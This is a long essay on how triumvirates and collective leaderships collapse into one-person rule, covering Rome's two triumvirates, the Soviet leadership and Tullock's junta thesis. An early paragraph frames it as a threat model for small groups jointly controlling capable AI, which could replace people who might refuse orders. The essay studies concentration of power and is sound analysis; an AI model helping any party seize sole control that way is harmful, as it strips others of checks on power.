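# How Triumvirates and Collective Leaderships Become One-Person Rule

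## Collective leadership and the ways it ends

Collective leadership is rule by a small group of nominal equals, none of whom can command the rest. The group may share a single office, as the three Roman triumvirs did from 43 BC, or sit on a committee, as the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party did on its Politburo. Some groups have had no common office and relied on a private pact. A committee of army officers is usually called a junta. Under one-person rule, one member decides alone and the others can no longer remove him.

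Many collective leaderships have ended with one man in charge, some within a few years of an agreement to prevent it. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors made a point of ruling together. That May, an editorial in the party newspaper *Pravda*, quoted in Wesson's *The USSR*, called collectivity the highest principle of party leadership. Five years later one of those successors, Nikita Khrushchev, headed both the party and the government.

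People who study advanced AI ask about this history because a few companies, governments or officials might one day jointly control very capable AI systems. Such systems could do work that past rulers needed soldiers and officials to do, and those people could refuse. If partners who share power tend to push one another out until one remains, dividing control among several protects everyone else less than it seems to.

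### Equal titles, unequal power

Gill (2019) points out in *Dictators and Leadership*, a study of Stalin and Mao, that the men around a dictator usually run a ministry, the security service, a branch of the armed forces or sometimes the party machine, as well as sitting on the ruling council. Besides the status of ruler that comes with the council seat, a man therefore has staff, a budget and people whose careers depend on him. These posts vary a good deal in importance, and a defence minister usually counts for more than a health minister. Colleagues will also hesitate to move against whoever commands the police or the army, because the attempt could provoke the attack they fear.

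Members of a collective leadership also have unequal information. Most government business never reaches the council because there is too much of it, and the responsible department decides how the rest is presented. A minister can therefore shape a decision before his nominal equals have heard of the problem. Money can also make members unequal. In the Roman pact of 60 BC, Crassus had an enormous fortune and Pompey had the loyalty of his veterans. Caesar had less of both, but he was about to become consul, the republic's highest regular office.

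Stalin's rise is the standard example of a dull office giving its holder more power than grander ones. When he became general secretary of the party in 1922, several of his colleagues had more distinguished revolutionary records. The post put him in charge of the party's central bureaucracy. In Gill's account, he used it to place supporters in responsible jobs and influence who sat in the Party Congress and the Central Committee, the two larger bodies that formally settled disputes among the leaders. By the end of 1930, the old revolutionaries who opposed him had lost their places on the Politburo.

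The Politburo met much less often in 1933 and 1934 than before, and the important discussions moved to Stalin's office. Members kept their titles and their right to attend Politburo meetings, but they went to the office meetings by invitation, generally when their own area was on the agenda.

Gill separates two kinds of leader who might emerge from such a group. A predominant leader is clearly the strongest member but generally works through his colleagues. A dominant leader overrides them whenever he likes and has more power than all of them combined. A collective leadership can include a predominant member for a long time, but it ends once one member becomes dominant. Gill considers Stalin predominant from 1930 to 1934 and dominant after that. He concedes that the distinction is unclear in practice, because a leader may get his way on foreign policy but not on farming, or in one year but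 not the next.

### The commitment problem

An example with two partners shows why a group that begins with roughly balanced power may have difficulty keeping that balance. Suppose A and B share control of a state, and no court or outside power has authority over them. Full control is worth 10, counting all future years, so each partner's half is worth 5. Either may try to expel the other by force. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner gains full control.

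If their forces are equal, each wins half the time, and an attacker can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. That is less than 5, so neither attacks. Attacking is the better choice only when the chance of winning is above 0.6.

Now suppose A will gain a new military command next year, and with it would win seven fights in ten. Attacking will then be worth 6 to him and will leave B with 2. A can promise today never to use the advantage, and he may mean it. But B knows that A will do better next year by breaking the promise than by keeping it, and that nobody will punish him. B can expect 4 if he fights now, while the sides are even, so he attacks even though he has no wish to rule alone. Each man can then expect only 4, when sharing would have given him 5.

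This is the commitment problem. Partners cannot believably promise not to use future power against each other, because nobody outside can enforce the promise. Surprise makes the problem worse. If striking first adds 0.15 to the attacker's chance of winning, even two equally strong partners can each expect 5.5 from attacking, so each has reason to move first. A more destructive fight makes attacking less attractive. If the damage rises to 3 for each side and surprise gives no advantage, an attack is worthwhile only when the chance of victory exceeds 0.8.

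In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) finds the same logic in African governments whose leading factions jointly controlled the army and police. No faction could be sure that the others would not use their armed followers to seize the state, so each tried to protect itself against a first strike. Such a strike is usually a coup, in which members of a regime remove their own leader by force or the threat of it.

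The political scientists Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a ruler's promise to share power is believable only if breaking it would leave him worse off. A deal must therefore shift power as well as divide the benefits of office. They call a deal that only divides the benefits a pure spoils transfer, and their example is the public-sector jobs that Saudi citizens receive in return for staying out of political organisation. The jobs are valuable, but they give their holders no way to make the ruler keep his side of the deal.

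Meng and colleagues describe two sources of enforcement. One is institutions, which may, for instance, give the weaker partner control over the agenda or empower a third party to judge disputes. But where institutions are weak, a promise to respect them is no more credible than any other promise. The weaker partner then needs coercive means of his own, which he can also use to attack. In the example above, the bargain is safe if troops raise B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, but B becomes the threat if they raise it to 0.7.

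The analysis starts from a ruler who decides whether to share power with a challenger, but a collective leadership in its early days has no such ruler. This probably makes sharing power harder, because each member is a possible challenger to every other and must watch several partners at once.

### Four outcomes

A collective leadership may persist even as members die, retire or lose their seats. The group goes on making decisions, and no member can command the rest. Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that power sharing without strong institutions lasts only where each side could credibly threaten to retake the state if the other shut it out. Their evidence comes mainly from sub-Saharan Africa and concerns social groups that can mobilise large numbers of people near the capital. A committee member with no following outside the committee is in a much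 weaker position, so their finding may not apply to him.

It may shrink to one, by expulsions, deaths or a gradual loss of influence among those who remain.

A collective leadership can also split into rival camps or territories, each with its own leader. A purge, in which a leader or ruling group removes colleagues or officials, can cause a split when those removed have somewhere to go and people to fight for them. In Roessler's African data, rulers were more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the three years after such a purge, those former allies and their ethnic kin were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had a place at the top. Some of that gap may exist because rulers have most reason to expel the partners they already expect to fight them. A split counts as the outcome only if it lasts. If one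 camp later defeats the other, the group has shrunk to one leader through civil war.

Finally, outsiders may overthrow the whole group, as exiled democrats did to the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens, in 403 BC. Svolik (2012) treats threats from the population and threats from fellow members of the elite as the two basic conflicts of any dictatorship. Only conflict within the elite directly affects whether the leaders can remain equals, although fear of an uprising or an invasion may keep together a group that would otherwise have split.

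### What counts as a collapse

A collective leadership has collapsed when one member can make major decisions without any colleague's agreement and the others cannot remove him, by vote or by force. Both conditions are necessary. Collective leadership survives under a chairman who usually gets his way if the committee can still dismiss him. It also survives the loss of one of three members, as long as the remaining two can check each other.

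Membership lists alone are poor evidence of one-person rule. Wesson thought a new tyrant's first task was practically always to replace his former equals with dependents, and heavy turnover at the top is often a sign that one man controls appointments. Yet all thirteen members of the Soviet Politburo of December 1930 won re-election in February 1934, one of them at the lower rank of candidate, even though the Politburo's business was moving into Stalin's office during those years. Better evidence comes from open disagreements in which the leader overrode his colleagues, from control over appointments and armed force, and above all from attempts to remove him.

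Such attempts are rare, which leaves some cases uncertain, including Khrushchev's. He was plainly the leading man by 1958, but his colleagues voted him out in 1964, so by that date at least he did not meet the test. In *Collective Leadership in Soviet Politics*, Gill (2018) gives the chapter on 1953 to 1964 a title about the limits of the predominant leader. Caesar's murder in 44 BC raises no such doubt, because both of his partners were already dead and his killers were senators who had never belonged to the pact.

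The main cases are these:

| Period | Members at the start | Founding bargain | Final ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–49 BC (First Triumvirate) | Pompey, Crassus, Julius Caesar | Private pact to support one another in Roman politics | Caesar |
| 43–31 BC (Second Triumvirate) | Mark Antony, Octavian, Lepidus | Law granting the three men supreme powers for five years; provinces divided among them | Octavian, later called Augustus |
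| AD 293–324 (Tetrarchy) | Diocletian, Maximian, Constantius, Galerius | Two senior emperors, each with a junior colleague, and a division of military duties by region | Constantine, son of Constantius |
| 1953–1958 (Soviet leadership after Stalin) | Malenkov, Beria, Molotov, Khrushchev and six others on the party Presidium, as the Politburo was then called | Division of party, government and police posts; promise of collective decisions | Khrushchev, with the reservation above |

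Constantine was not one of the four founders of the Tetrarchy, so the test has to include people who later joined a ruling group as well as its original members.

### Tullock's claim

Gordon Tullock, an American economist who applied economic reasoning to politics, wrote of ruling committees that "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man". *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) starts from this sentence and presents it as a forceful version of a popular view that, without strong institutions to secure consensus and regulate succession, nondemocratic governments soon decay into personal rule. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, he meant his 1987 book *Autocracy* to start a discussion, since most societies in most periods had lived under dictators or kings and scholars had done too little to understand them. He had also noticed that the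 people who overthrow a government have mostly been high officials in it.

Tullock argues that sooner or later some member of a junta tries to take over. If he fails, the others expel him and the junta shrinks by one. If he succeeds, he rules alone. A junta of five will therefore be down to one man after at most four attempts, even if every attempt fails.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the survivors leave the empty seat unfilled or give it to someone without real power. The Tetrarchy, by contrast, had junior emperors waiting to move up. The second is that members keep plotting even though they have seen what happens to plotters. The third is that the others will expel a failed plotter even when a smaller group leaves each of them more exposed. Acemoglu and colleagues use a formal model to dispute this third assumption.

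"Characteristically" is also a claim about frequency, which the four cases in the table cannot settle. Each ended with a single leader, and they are famous partly for that reason. A fair count would have to include the less famous committees that governed for decades without one member taking control.

Wesson, writing in the early 1970s as Leonid Brezhnev was emerging as the leading Soviet figure, also expected power in such a group to drift towards one man, but without a plot. In his account, the future boss promotes his friends until being in his favour matters more than anything else, and the early stages are so inconspicuous that colleagues find it hard to say when they should resist. Their agreements with one another have no legal force, and the moral force weakens as new issues arise and memories of the last dictator fade.

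Wesson thought that collective rule returned after a single leader died or fell from power. The remaining Soviet leaders went back to ruling together after Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev, and he estimated that each period of collective rule lasted five to seven years. Stalin ruled alone in 1938, for example, but a committee was in charge in 1955 and again in 1966.

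## The two Roman triumvirates

Only the second of Rome's two triumvirates was an office. In 43 BC a law made Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus *triumviri*, members of a board of three with authority over the whole state. The pact that Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar made in 60 BC gave them no title, and it was named the First Triumvirate only later, according to Macmillan's history textbook. Each group extended its arrangements once, by five years, and lost one member well before it ended in a war between the other two.

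The Roman Republic had no single head. Two consuls served together for one year. The Senate, made up of former magistrates, controlled money and most provincial appointments, and any of the ten tribunes could veto almost any public act. Provincial governors commanded the legions, whose soldiers looked to their general for land and plunder. A general who gave up his command lost much of his influence over them.

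Apart from Cicero's letters and speeches, which stop in 43 BC, the fullest accounts come from men who lived under the emperors. The biographers Plutarch and Suetonius wrote around the early second century AD, Appian of Alexandria a generation later, and the senator Cassius Dio in the early third century. They used older histories, most of which are now lost, and they all knew that the events they described had ended in monarchy.

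### The pact of 60 BC

Pompey landed in Italy in 62 BC after conquering much of the Near East. Many people expected him to march on Rome, but Plutarch writes in his life of Pompey that he sent his soldiers home and travelled to the city with a few friends. He then needed the Senate to ratify his settlements with eastern kings and cities and to find land for his veterans, and he no longer had an army to pressure senators with. Lucullus, the general he had displaced in the east, attacked the settlements, and Cato, the Senate's most stubborn traditionalist, backed Lucullus.

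Crassus had money and a noble family but much less military glory than Pompey. He had also backed the companies that collected taxes in the province of Asia, which had bid too much for their contract and wanted a partial refund. Caesar was in debt, and Suetonius records in his life of Caesar that creditors tried to stop him from leaving to govern Spain. When he came home to stand for consul, he had to give up a triumph, a prized victory parade, because he had to wait outside the city for it and the Senate would not let him stand from there. Leading senators then used bribes to get Bibulus, who was hostile to him, elected as his colleague, and set aside only woods and pastures for the new consuls to govern after their term.

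Cassius Dio, in book 37 of his *Roman History*, reconstructs the motives of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus. In Dio's account, Caesar reasoned that if he befriended only one of the other two, the man left out would oppose him, and that people work harder to block an enemy than to promote a friend, so he reconciled them. Pompey joined because he had turned out weaker than he expected and feared that Crassus and Caesar would overthrow him. Crassus hoped Caesar and Pompey would become evenly matched rivals, so that both would court him and neither would come out on top. Dio, writing nearly three centuries later, cannot have known any of this. The long-range plan he gives Caesar, of mastering everyone through his two friends and then mastering each friend through the other, looks inferred from the result. The men's immediate interests are more believable, since the laws of 59 BC satisfied them.

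According to Suetonius, the three agreed that nothing should happen in public affairs that displeased any of them, which gave each man a veto. They swore oaths and, Dio adds, hid the alliance for as long as they could, so no outsider could hold them to it.

As consul in 59 BC, Caesar put the proposals to the assembly. In Plutarch's *Life of Caesar*, he stands between Crassus and Pompey and asks whether they approve of his land law. Pompey promised to defend it with sword and shield if its opponents used swords, and his soldiers filled the city. The crowd broke the rods of office of Bibulus, the other consul, and someone emptied a basket of dung over his head. Bibulus spent his last eight months as consul at home. The new laws ratified Pompey's settlements, distributed land and cut a third from what the tax companies owed. Caesar received Illyricum and Gaul on both sides of the Alps, with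 four legions, for five years. Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia, who had been due to marry another man within days.

Pompey and Crassus received most of their reward within the year. Caesar got an army and five years to make it larger, richer and more loyal to him. The bargain closely fits Meng and colleagues' distinction between sharing spoils and sharing power, because Pompey and Crassus mainly took spoils while Caesar took the means of coercion.

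### Luca

The pact was in trouble by 56 BC. The tribune Clodius had turned his street gangs on Pompey, and Cicero wrote in a letter that February that Pompey believed Crassus was behind it. A friend urged Pompey to divorce Julia and join the Senate's side, but he refused. Lucius Domitius Ahenobarbus, a strong candidate for the consulship of 55 BC, was promising to take away Caesar's armies.

That spring Caesar brought Pompey and Crassus to Luca, at the southern edge of his province. About two hundred senators also came, so the alliance can have kept little of its original secrecy. The three agreed that Pompey and Crassus would become consuls for 55 BC, with votes from soldiers whom Caesar would send home on leave. The two would then take provinces and armies of their own and give Caesar another five years of command. When Domitius stayed in the race at Cato's urging, armed men attacked his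 party, killing the torch-bearer and wounding Cato in the arm. Crassus received Syria. Pompey received Spain and four legions, two of which he lent to Caesar, and he governed through deputies so that he could stay near Rome.

The agreement at Luca was more balanced than the original pact. Since 58 BC Caesar had been the only one of the three with a large army. Now all three would have one, and each could hope to defend his own share, which was necessary because no outsider would enforce the bargain. Arming all three also meant that any later quarrel would be between armies.

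### The partnership of two

Julia died in childbirth in 54 BC, and her baby died a few days later. The next year Crassus crossed the Euphrates to attack the Parthian empire and lost a battle near Carrhae in which his son died. According to the surviving summaries of Livy's history, the Parthian commander invited Crassus to a conference about a truce, and Crassus died there struggling with his captors. Appian claims in *Civil Wars* that fewer than 10,000 of his 100,000 men escaped to Syria. The army was probably less than half that size, but the loss was enormous. Caesar and Pompey brought no one into the pact to replace Crassus.

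Caesar tried to replace the marriage by offering Pompey his great-niece Octavia, who was already married, and asking to marry Pompey's daughter himself. Pompey instead married Cornelia, the widow of Crassus's son.

Early in 52 BC, the politician Milo's men killed Clodius on the Appian Way, and mourners burned down the Senate house with his body in it. Rioting and bribery had already stopped the elections, so Rome had no consuls. Some people wanted Pompey as dictator, and others wanted Caesar as consul. Bibulus, whom Pompey's supporters had once driven from the Forum, proposed making Pompey consul without a colleague. The Senate agreed, though it had never done this before. Dio explains that the senators feared both men, wanted to keep Caesar out of the office, and hoped to draw Pompey away from the people and over to their own side.

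At Luca, Caesar and Pompey had each been promised five years in command, but that year only Pompey's term was extended. He received another four years in Spain according to Plutarch, or five according to Dio, with 1,000 talents a year to pay his troops. Caesar's command kept its old end date, which historians still dispute but place between March 50 and March 49 BC.

Nobody could prosecute a governor or a consul while he held office, so Caesar wanted to pass straight from one post to the other. Even a few months as a private citizen would have been dangerous, because Cato had sworn to prosecute him the moment he disbanded his army. In 52 BC the tribunes, with Pompey's help, carried a law allowing Caesar to stand for consul without coming to Rome. Pompey then passed a general law requiring candidates to appear in person. Suetonius says that Pompey forgot to exempt Caesar and corrected the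 text only after the bronze copy was in the treasury.

### The vote to disarm

In 51 BC the consul Marcus Marcellus proposed replacing Caesar before his command ended. Pompey opposed this but made clear that the command must end on time. In 50 BC the Senate asked Pompey and Caesar for one legion each to fight the Parthians. Pompey contributed a legion he had lent to Caesar, so Caesar lost two. Neither legion went to Syria, and both ended up under Pompey.

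Caesar replied through Curio, a tribune he had bought by paying off his heavy debts. Curio proposed that Caesar and Pompey give up their armies at the same time. In Appian's account, he argued that Pompey would never resign once he no longer had Caesar to fear, and that until both disarmed it was safer to leave each able to oppose the other. It was a good argument, and people threw flowers at Curio in the street.

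In December 50 BC another consul from the same family, Gaius Marcellus, had the Senate vote on Caesar and Pompey separately. It voted to send successors to Caesar and voted against removing Pompey. Curio then proposed that both men lay down their commands, and the motion passed by 370 votes to 22. Marcellus dismissed the meeting, telling the senators to enjoy having Caesar for a master. Soon afterwards, on a false report that Caesar was marching on the city, he went out to Pompey and handed him a sword, though no vote had authorised him to do so.

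Cassius Dio describes a very different vote in January 49 BC, in which nobody supported disarming Pompey and everyone except Curio and Marcus Caelius supported disarming Caesar. The senators had to vote by walking to one side of the chamber, and Pompey had troops in the suburbs. Appian and Dio are probably describing two meetings a few weeks apart. Plutarch says that Antony, then a tribune, put the question of joint disarmament, but he agrees with Appian that the senators overwhelmingly favoured it when they had the choice.

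A deal was still possible. Suetonius reports that Caesar offered to give up eight legions and Gaul beyond the Alps, keeping two legions and the nearer Gaul, or even just one legion and Illyricum, until he had won the election. Cicero tried to broker a version that would leave Caesar 6,000 soldiers. Plutarch says Pompey was ready to accept it, but the consul Lentulus would not let him, and drove Antony and Curio out of the Senate. Caesar then crossed the Rubicon, the river that bounded his province, with about 5,000 infantry and 300 cavalry. He controlled Italy within sixty days. In 48 BC he defeated Pompey at Pharsalus in Greece. Pompey fled to Egypt, where the king's advisers had him killed.

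### Did two deaths cause the war?

Plutarch thought the deaths of Julia and Crassus freed Pompey and Caesar to turn on each other. Julia's marriage to Pompey had "veiled rather than restrained" the two men's ambition, he writes. They had treated each other fairly because they feared Crassus, who was like a third fighter waiting to take on the winner.

The evidence that Julia's death divided Pompey and Caesar is weak, and Plutarch half concedes this in his wording. After she died, Pompey lent Caesar another legion when the Gauls had destroyed part of Caesar's army. He helped Caesar obtain his electoral privilege in 52 BC, and in 51 he still opposed Caesar's early recall. Other family ties did not protect Caesar either. Gaius Marcellus, the consul who gave Pompey the sword, was married to Octavia, the great-niece whom Caesar had offered to Pompey.

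Crassus's death is harder to dismiss as a cause of the civil war. While he lived, whichever of Caesar and Pompey destroyed the other would have come out of the fight weakened and facing a rich man with an army. Some formal models of three-member groups rely on a similar fear of what happens after the first member is removed. But Crassus could equally have joined one of them to destroy the other, and a victory over the Parthians would have made him a new danger to both. The war also began about three and a half years after he died at Carrhae, so his death alone cannot explain its timing.

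Plutarch himself gives another explanation in his life of Caesar. He says the friendship of Caesar and Pompey caused the wars, because they worked together to break the aristocracy and only then quarrelled. He credits Cato with saying much the same. The idea probably goes back to eyewitnesses. Asinius Pollio, who was with Caesar at the Rubicon, wrote a history of the civil wars that is now lost, and a poem Horace addressed to him suggests that his account started in 60 BC.

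In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), the historian Erich Gruen argued that historians should stop interpreting the republic's last decades in light of the civil war, and that no breakdown or moral decline explains its fall, according to the Obstinate Classicist's summary of the book (2013). Robert Morstein-Marx, a student of Gruen's, makes a similar argument in a study of Caesar. According to the *Claremont Review of Books*, he thinks that compromise was possible until Cato made it impossible, and that repeated civil wars brought down a healthy republic. Benespen's *The Long View* (2019), a reader's response to a review of Gruen, doubts that hindsight can be ruled out so completely and cites Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The fact that war happened is some evidence that it was likely, but it is only one observation, and unlikely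 wars sometimes happen too.

The 370 votes support Gruen in one respect, since very few senators wanted to fight. But the senators had no troops, and disarming both men would have been less equal than it looked. Suetonius mentions a belief that Caesar could recall his veterans faster than Pompey could gather his new recruits. Caelius wrote to Cicero in August 50 BC that Pompey would not allow Caesar to become consul until he gave up his army, while Caesar was convinced that he would not be safe without it. Pompey's own experience is unlikely to have reassured either man. After disbanding his army in 62 BC, he had waited three years for the Senate to ratify his work.

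Caesar and Pompey both came close to accepting terms that would have avoided war, but nobody could guarantee those terms. After Crassus's death, the Senate's leaders were best placed to act as a third party, but the most determined of them preferred to arm one side.

### The law of 43 BC

Caesar ruled Rome as dictator until a group of senators murdered him in March 44 BC. His follower Antony, then consul, soon fell out with Octavian, Caesar's eighteen-year-old great-nephew and adopted heir. Octavian raised his own troops and in April 43 BC helped the Senate's generals defeat Antony at Mutina in northern Italy. The Senate then began promoting Caesar's killers. Appian describes Octavian writing to Pollio and to Lepidus, a former deputy of Caesar's with an army in Gaul, to warn that Caesar's supporters would share Antony's fate one by one. Antony had meanwhile retreated across the Alps and joined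 Lepidus.

Antony, Octavian and Lepidus met in the autumn of 43 BC on a small river island. Appian reports that Antony and Octavian lined up five legions each and walked to the bridges with 300 men apiece. Lepidus had gone ahead to search the island, and waved his cloak to show it was safe. After two days they had a written agreement. Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus took southern Gaul and Spain, and Octavian, who had the weakest bargaining position, took Africa, Sicily and Sardinia. Brutus and Cassius, the leaders of Caesar's killers, still held the east. Antony and Octavian would each take twenty legions against them while Lepidus looked after Rome. Lepidus handed over seven of his ten legions to bring their armies up to that size.

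The tribune Titius proposed the new office to the assembly on 27 November 43 BC, with soldiers posted around the city, and it passed at once. The *lex Titia* gave the three men the power of consuls for five years and the right to choose the annual magistrates for the whole term. Appian thinks they avoided the title of dictator because Antony had abolished it the year before. Pina Polo (2020) notes in *The Triumviral Period* that in practice their powers went well beyond those consuls had traditionally held.

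The triumvirs had already started killing people through a proscription, a published list of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. Appian counts about 300 senators and 2,000 equestrians, the wealthy class below the Senate. The triumvirs wanted revenge, and they needed money because Brutus and Cassius were collecting the taxes of the richest provinces. They also feared leaving enemies behind, since Antony and Octavian were about to leave Italy. The triumvirs traded victims, and Octavian gave up Cicero, who had been his ally that spring. Lepidus's brother and Antony's uncle were also on the list, though both escaped. After the killings, none of the three could easily change sides and make peace with the Senate, as Pompey had done. They may not have intended the killings to bind them together, since the need for cash seems enough to explain them.

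### Philippi to Tarentum

In October 42 BC Antony and Octavian beat Brutus and Cassius in two battles at Philippi in northern Greece. Antony, who was mostly responsible for the victory, took charge of the east. Octavian went back to Italy to find land for tens of thousands of veterans. Antony and Octavian accused Lepidus of dealing with Sextus Pompey, Pompey the Great's younger son, who had a fleet in Sicily. They reassigned Lepidus's provinces, though he later received Africa.

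Finding the land meant taking it from people who had done nothing wrong. Antony's brother Lucius, a consul in 41 BC, took up their complaints together with Antony's wife Fulvia. Lucius and Fulvia also complained that Antony's veterans were getting less than Octavian's, according to *Perusia and Sicily*, a chapter from an older biography of Augustus. The dispute became a war, and Octavian starved Lucius into surrender at Perusia early in 40 BC. Antony was in Egypt. His generals in Italy had about thirteen legions, according to Appian, but they retreated to the coast after the defeat, and two legions soon defected to Octavian. When Antony's governor in Gaul died that summer, Octavian took over his army as well.

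Antony sailed for Italy, found the port of Brundisium closed to him, and besieged it. A full-scale war looked certain until the soldiers, many of whom had served together under Caesar, made clear they would not fight. Friends of both men then negotiated the pact of Brundisium, which gave Octavian the west and Antony the east, with a boundary in what is now northern Albania. Lepidus kept Africa, and Antony and Octavian could both recruit in Italy. Fulvia had just died, so Antony married Octavian's sister Octavia, whose husband, Gaius Marcellus, had also died recently. Caesar had earlier offered Octavia to Pompey in marriage.

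Sextus Pompey could still cut off Rome's imported grain, and hungry crowds pushed Octavian and Antony into talks with him. At Misenum in 39 BC they recognised his control of Sicily, Sardinia and Corsica and promised him southern Greece, and he lifted the blockade. *The Fall of Lepidus* (Ancient Roman History 31-14) observes that Lepidus's position weakened when Sextus joined the arrangement, because Lepidus was no longer the only third party. Within a year one of Sextus's admirals had handed Sardinia to Octavian, and Octavian and Sextus were at war again.

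The triumvirs' legal term ran out at the end of 38 BC, but they stayed in power. In 37 BC Antony arrived off southern Italy with a large fleet, and his wife Octavia persuaded him and her brother Octavian to meet near Tarentum. Appian writes that the two men rowed out alone to each other in small boats and argued about whose bank to land on. Octavian rode back in Antony's chariot and slept at his lodgings without guards. They renewed the triumvirate for five years "without again asking the people", in Appian's words. They also agreed to exchange ships, which Octavian needed against Sextus, for soldiers, which Antony needed for a war with Parthia. Antony handed over 120 ships immediately, but Octavian never sent the 20,000 soldiers he had promised in return.

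### Lepidus loses his legions

Antony's ships helped Octavian invade Sicily in 36 BC, and Lepidus came from Africa to join him with twelve legions. Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet. Eight of Sextus's legions then surrendered to Lepidus, who let them join his own men in plundering Messana. Lepidus now had twenty-two legions and, according to Appian, tried to keep Sicily, arguing that he had landed first. He also offered to exchange Sicily and Africa for the provinces he had originally held. Dio adds that he demanded everything due to him under the first agreement. His case was reasonable on paper, but he could only make it to Octavian.

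Octavian sent agents into Lepidus's camp and then went in himself with a few companions. The soldiers were sick of civil war and thought Lepidus lazy. Those who had just surrendered also worried that their terms might be worthless unless Octavian confirmed them, and they went over to him first. In the scuffle that followed, a weapon struck Octavian's breastplate. The rest left through that day and night, including men Lepidus had armed to stop the others. Lepidus held on to one of the standards until its bearer told him to let go or die. Octavian sent him to Rome as a private citizen and let him remain chief priest.

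Octavian now had forty-five legions and 600 warships. His troops promptly mutinied to demand discharge and rewards, and he discharged 20,000 of them. He also announced that he would resign when Antony came back from Parthia, saying that the civil wars were over. This promise committed him to little, because Antony was far away and Octavian alone would decide when the time was right.

### The breach and the winner's version

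After his Parthian campaign failed badly in 36 BC, Antony came to depend more on money and supplies from Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt. According to CLT's *Texts in Context*, in 34 BC he declared that her son Caesarion was Julius Caesar's true heir, and distributed eastern kingdoms among his own children by her. Octavian's own political position rested on being Caesar's heir. Antony also had complaints against Octavian. According to Plutarch's life of Antony, he complained that Octavian had kept Sicily, taken over Lepidus's army and territory, and given almost all the available land in Italy to his own veterans.

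The second five-year term expired at the end of 33 BC, or possibly a year later, since the evidence conflicts. In 32 BC both consuls supported Antony. When Octavian appeared in the Senate with armed supporters, the consuls left for Antony's camp, and many senators went with them. Antony divorced Octavia. Octavian seized a document he said was Antony's will, read it out, and had war declared on Cleopatra alone. Octavian's fleet defeated Antony and Cleopatra's at Actium, off western Greece, on 2 September 31 BC. Antony killed himself in Alexandria the following summer.

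Nearly all of this history comes from the winner's side. Late in life Augustus, as Octavian then called himself, wrote the *Res Gestae*, an account of his achievements that survives mainly as an inscription at Ancyra, now Ankara. It never names Antony or Lepidus. It describes the war with Sextus as the suppression of pirates, and claims that all Italy voluntarily swore loyalty to Augustus and demanded him as leader for Actium. It also claims that he was triumvir for ten consecutive years, which hides the months between the end of the first term and the meeting at Tarentum. *The Triumvirs*, from an older history of the period, judges that the true story of Antony and Cleopatra is largely lost and that most surviving accounts give the victor's version.

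*The triumviral period* (2021), a review of the volume Pina Polo edited, singles out Andrea Raggi's work on official documents found in the Greek east. Letters from the city of Aphrodisias show that Antony accepted Octavian's right to intervene in his half of the empire, so the two halves were less separate than a map suggests. Most of the surviving documents date from 41 to 39 BC, and Raggi suspects that someone later suppressed Antony's. Pina Polo finds that ordinary magistrates continued their routine work throughout the period, and that Augustus exaggerated the chaos he claimed to have ended.

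The stories about character are therefore less reliable than the numbers of legions, the terms of the agreements and the order of events, though Appian's troop figures also need caution. Portraying Lepidus as lazy and Antony as besotted suited Augustus, as did the idea that he had resorted to force reluctantly.

### What the safeguards were worth

The *lex Titia* gave the triumvirs a public title and a scheduled end date for their power, which Caesar, Pompey and Crassus never had. But it gave them no way to settle disputes among themselves, and it made outside help less likely. In the 50s BC the Senate could still debate the commands of Pompey and Caesar and pass a motion neither could ignore. Under the triumvirs it grew too large to debate productively, and Marie-Claire Ferriès, in the same volume, thinks this suited them. When Lepidus appealed to his original rights, therefore, the statute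 helped him no more than Crassus's secret oath would have.

Marriages served to some extent as a channel of communication. Octavia brought the two sides together at Tarentum and persuaded Antony to give her brother Octavian ten extra ships and Octavian to provide a bodyguard of 1,000 men, but she could not make Octavian send the soldiers he owed. Other marriages were short. Octavian married Antony's stepdaughter Clodia in 43 BC and sent her back when he quarrelled with her mother, Fulvia. He married a relative of Sextus Pompey in 40 BC and divorced her the next year. Hannah Cornwell, also writing in Pina Polo's collection, notes that the period's constant talk of *concordia*, or harmony, concerned relations between individuals more than the community. These marriages could produce harmony of that personal kind, which either husband could end with a divorce.

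A common enemy held the partners together more effectively while he lasted. The threat from Brutus and Cassius kept Antony and Octavian together until Philippi, and the war at Perusia began about a year later. Lepidus fell weeks after Sextus's defeat. Appian says that Octavian and Antony had long suspected their ambitions would collide once other rivals were gone. Experimenters have since looked for the same pattern among allies in the laboratory. The earlier triumvirate never defeated its enemy, Cato's group in the Senate, which broke up the partnership by offering one partner a better alliance.

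Separate armies protected a triumvir only if the soldiers were willing to fight his colleague. Soldiers refused to do so at Brundisium, which led to peace, and again in Sicily, where Lepidus lost power as a result. His twenty-two legions protected him less than the three he had kept in 43 BC, because at least eight of them had no reason to prefer him to Octavian. Years of pay, victories and promised farms tied Antony's and Octavian's older troops to their generals.

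Tullock's description of a failed bid followed by expulsion fits only Lepidus, whom Octavian expelled, since Crassus was killed by a foreign enemy. Even Lepidus is an imperfect fit, because Tullock imagines the other members acting together, whereas Octavian acted alone and kept the gains for himself, which gave Antony a grievance. In both triumvirates the survivors did not replace the lost member, so neither had a third man to ally with against the other.

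The renewals at Luca and Tarentum postponed the danger each man would face if he gave up his command, but did not remove it. Everybody got something he needed immediately, such as a consulship, a fleet or legal cover for another five years. But the balance of power kept shifting as Caesar used the extra time to finish conquering Gaul and build up a devoted army, and Octavian used his to absorb Sicily, Africa and most of Lepidus's troops. A fixed term would have been a safeguard if someone could have forced the holder to leave. Since no one could, the end date mainly marked when each partner would be exposed. Caesar would not risk a few months without an army in 49 BC, and seventeen years later Octavian kept his legions after letting his title lapse.

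## The Tetrarchy of Diocletian

From AD 293, four emperors ruled the Roman world together as the Tetrarchy. Unlike the triumvirates, the Tetrarchy had a member, Diocletian, who could settle quarrels between partners, and the four never went to war with one another while he ruled. He abdicated in May 305. Within two years one emperor was marching on Rome to remove another, and in 324 Constantine, the son of one of the original four, became sole ruler.

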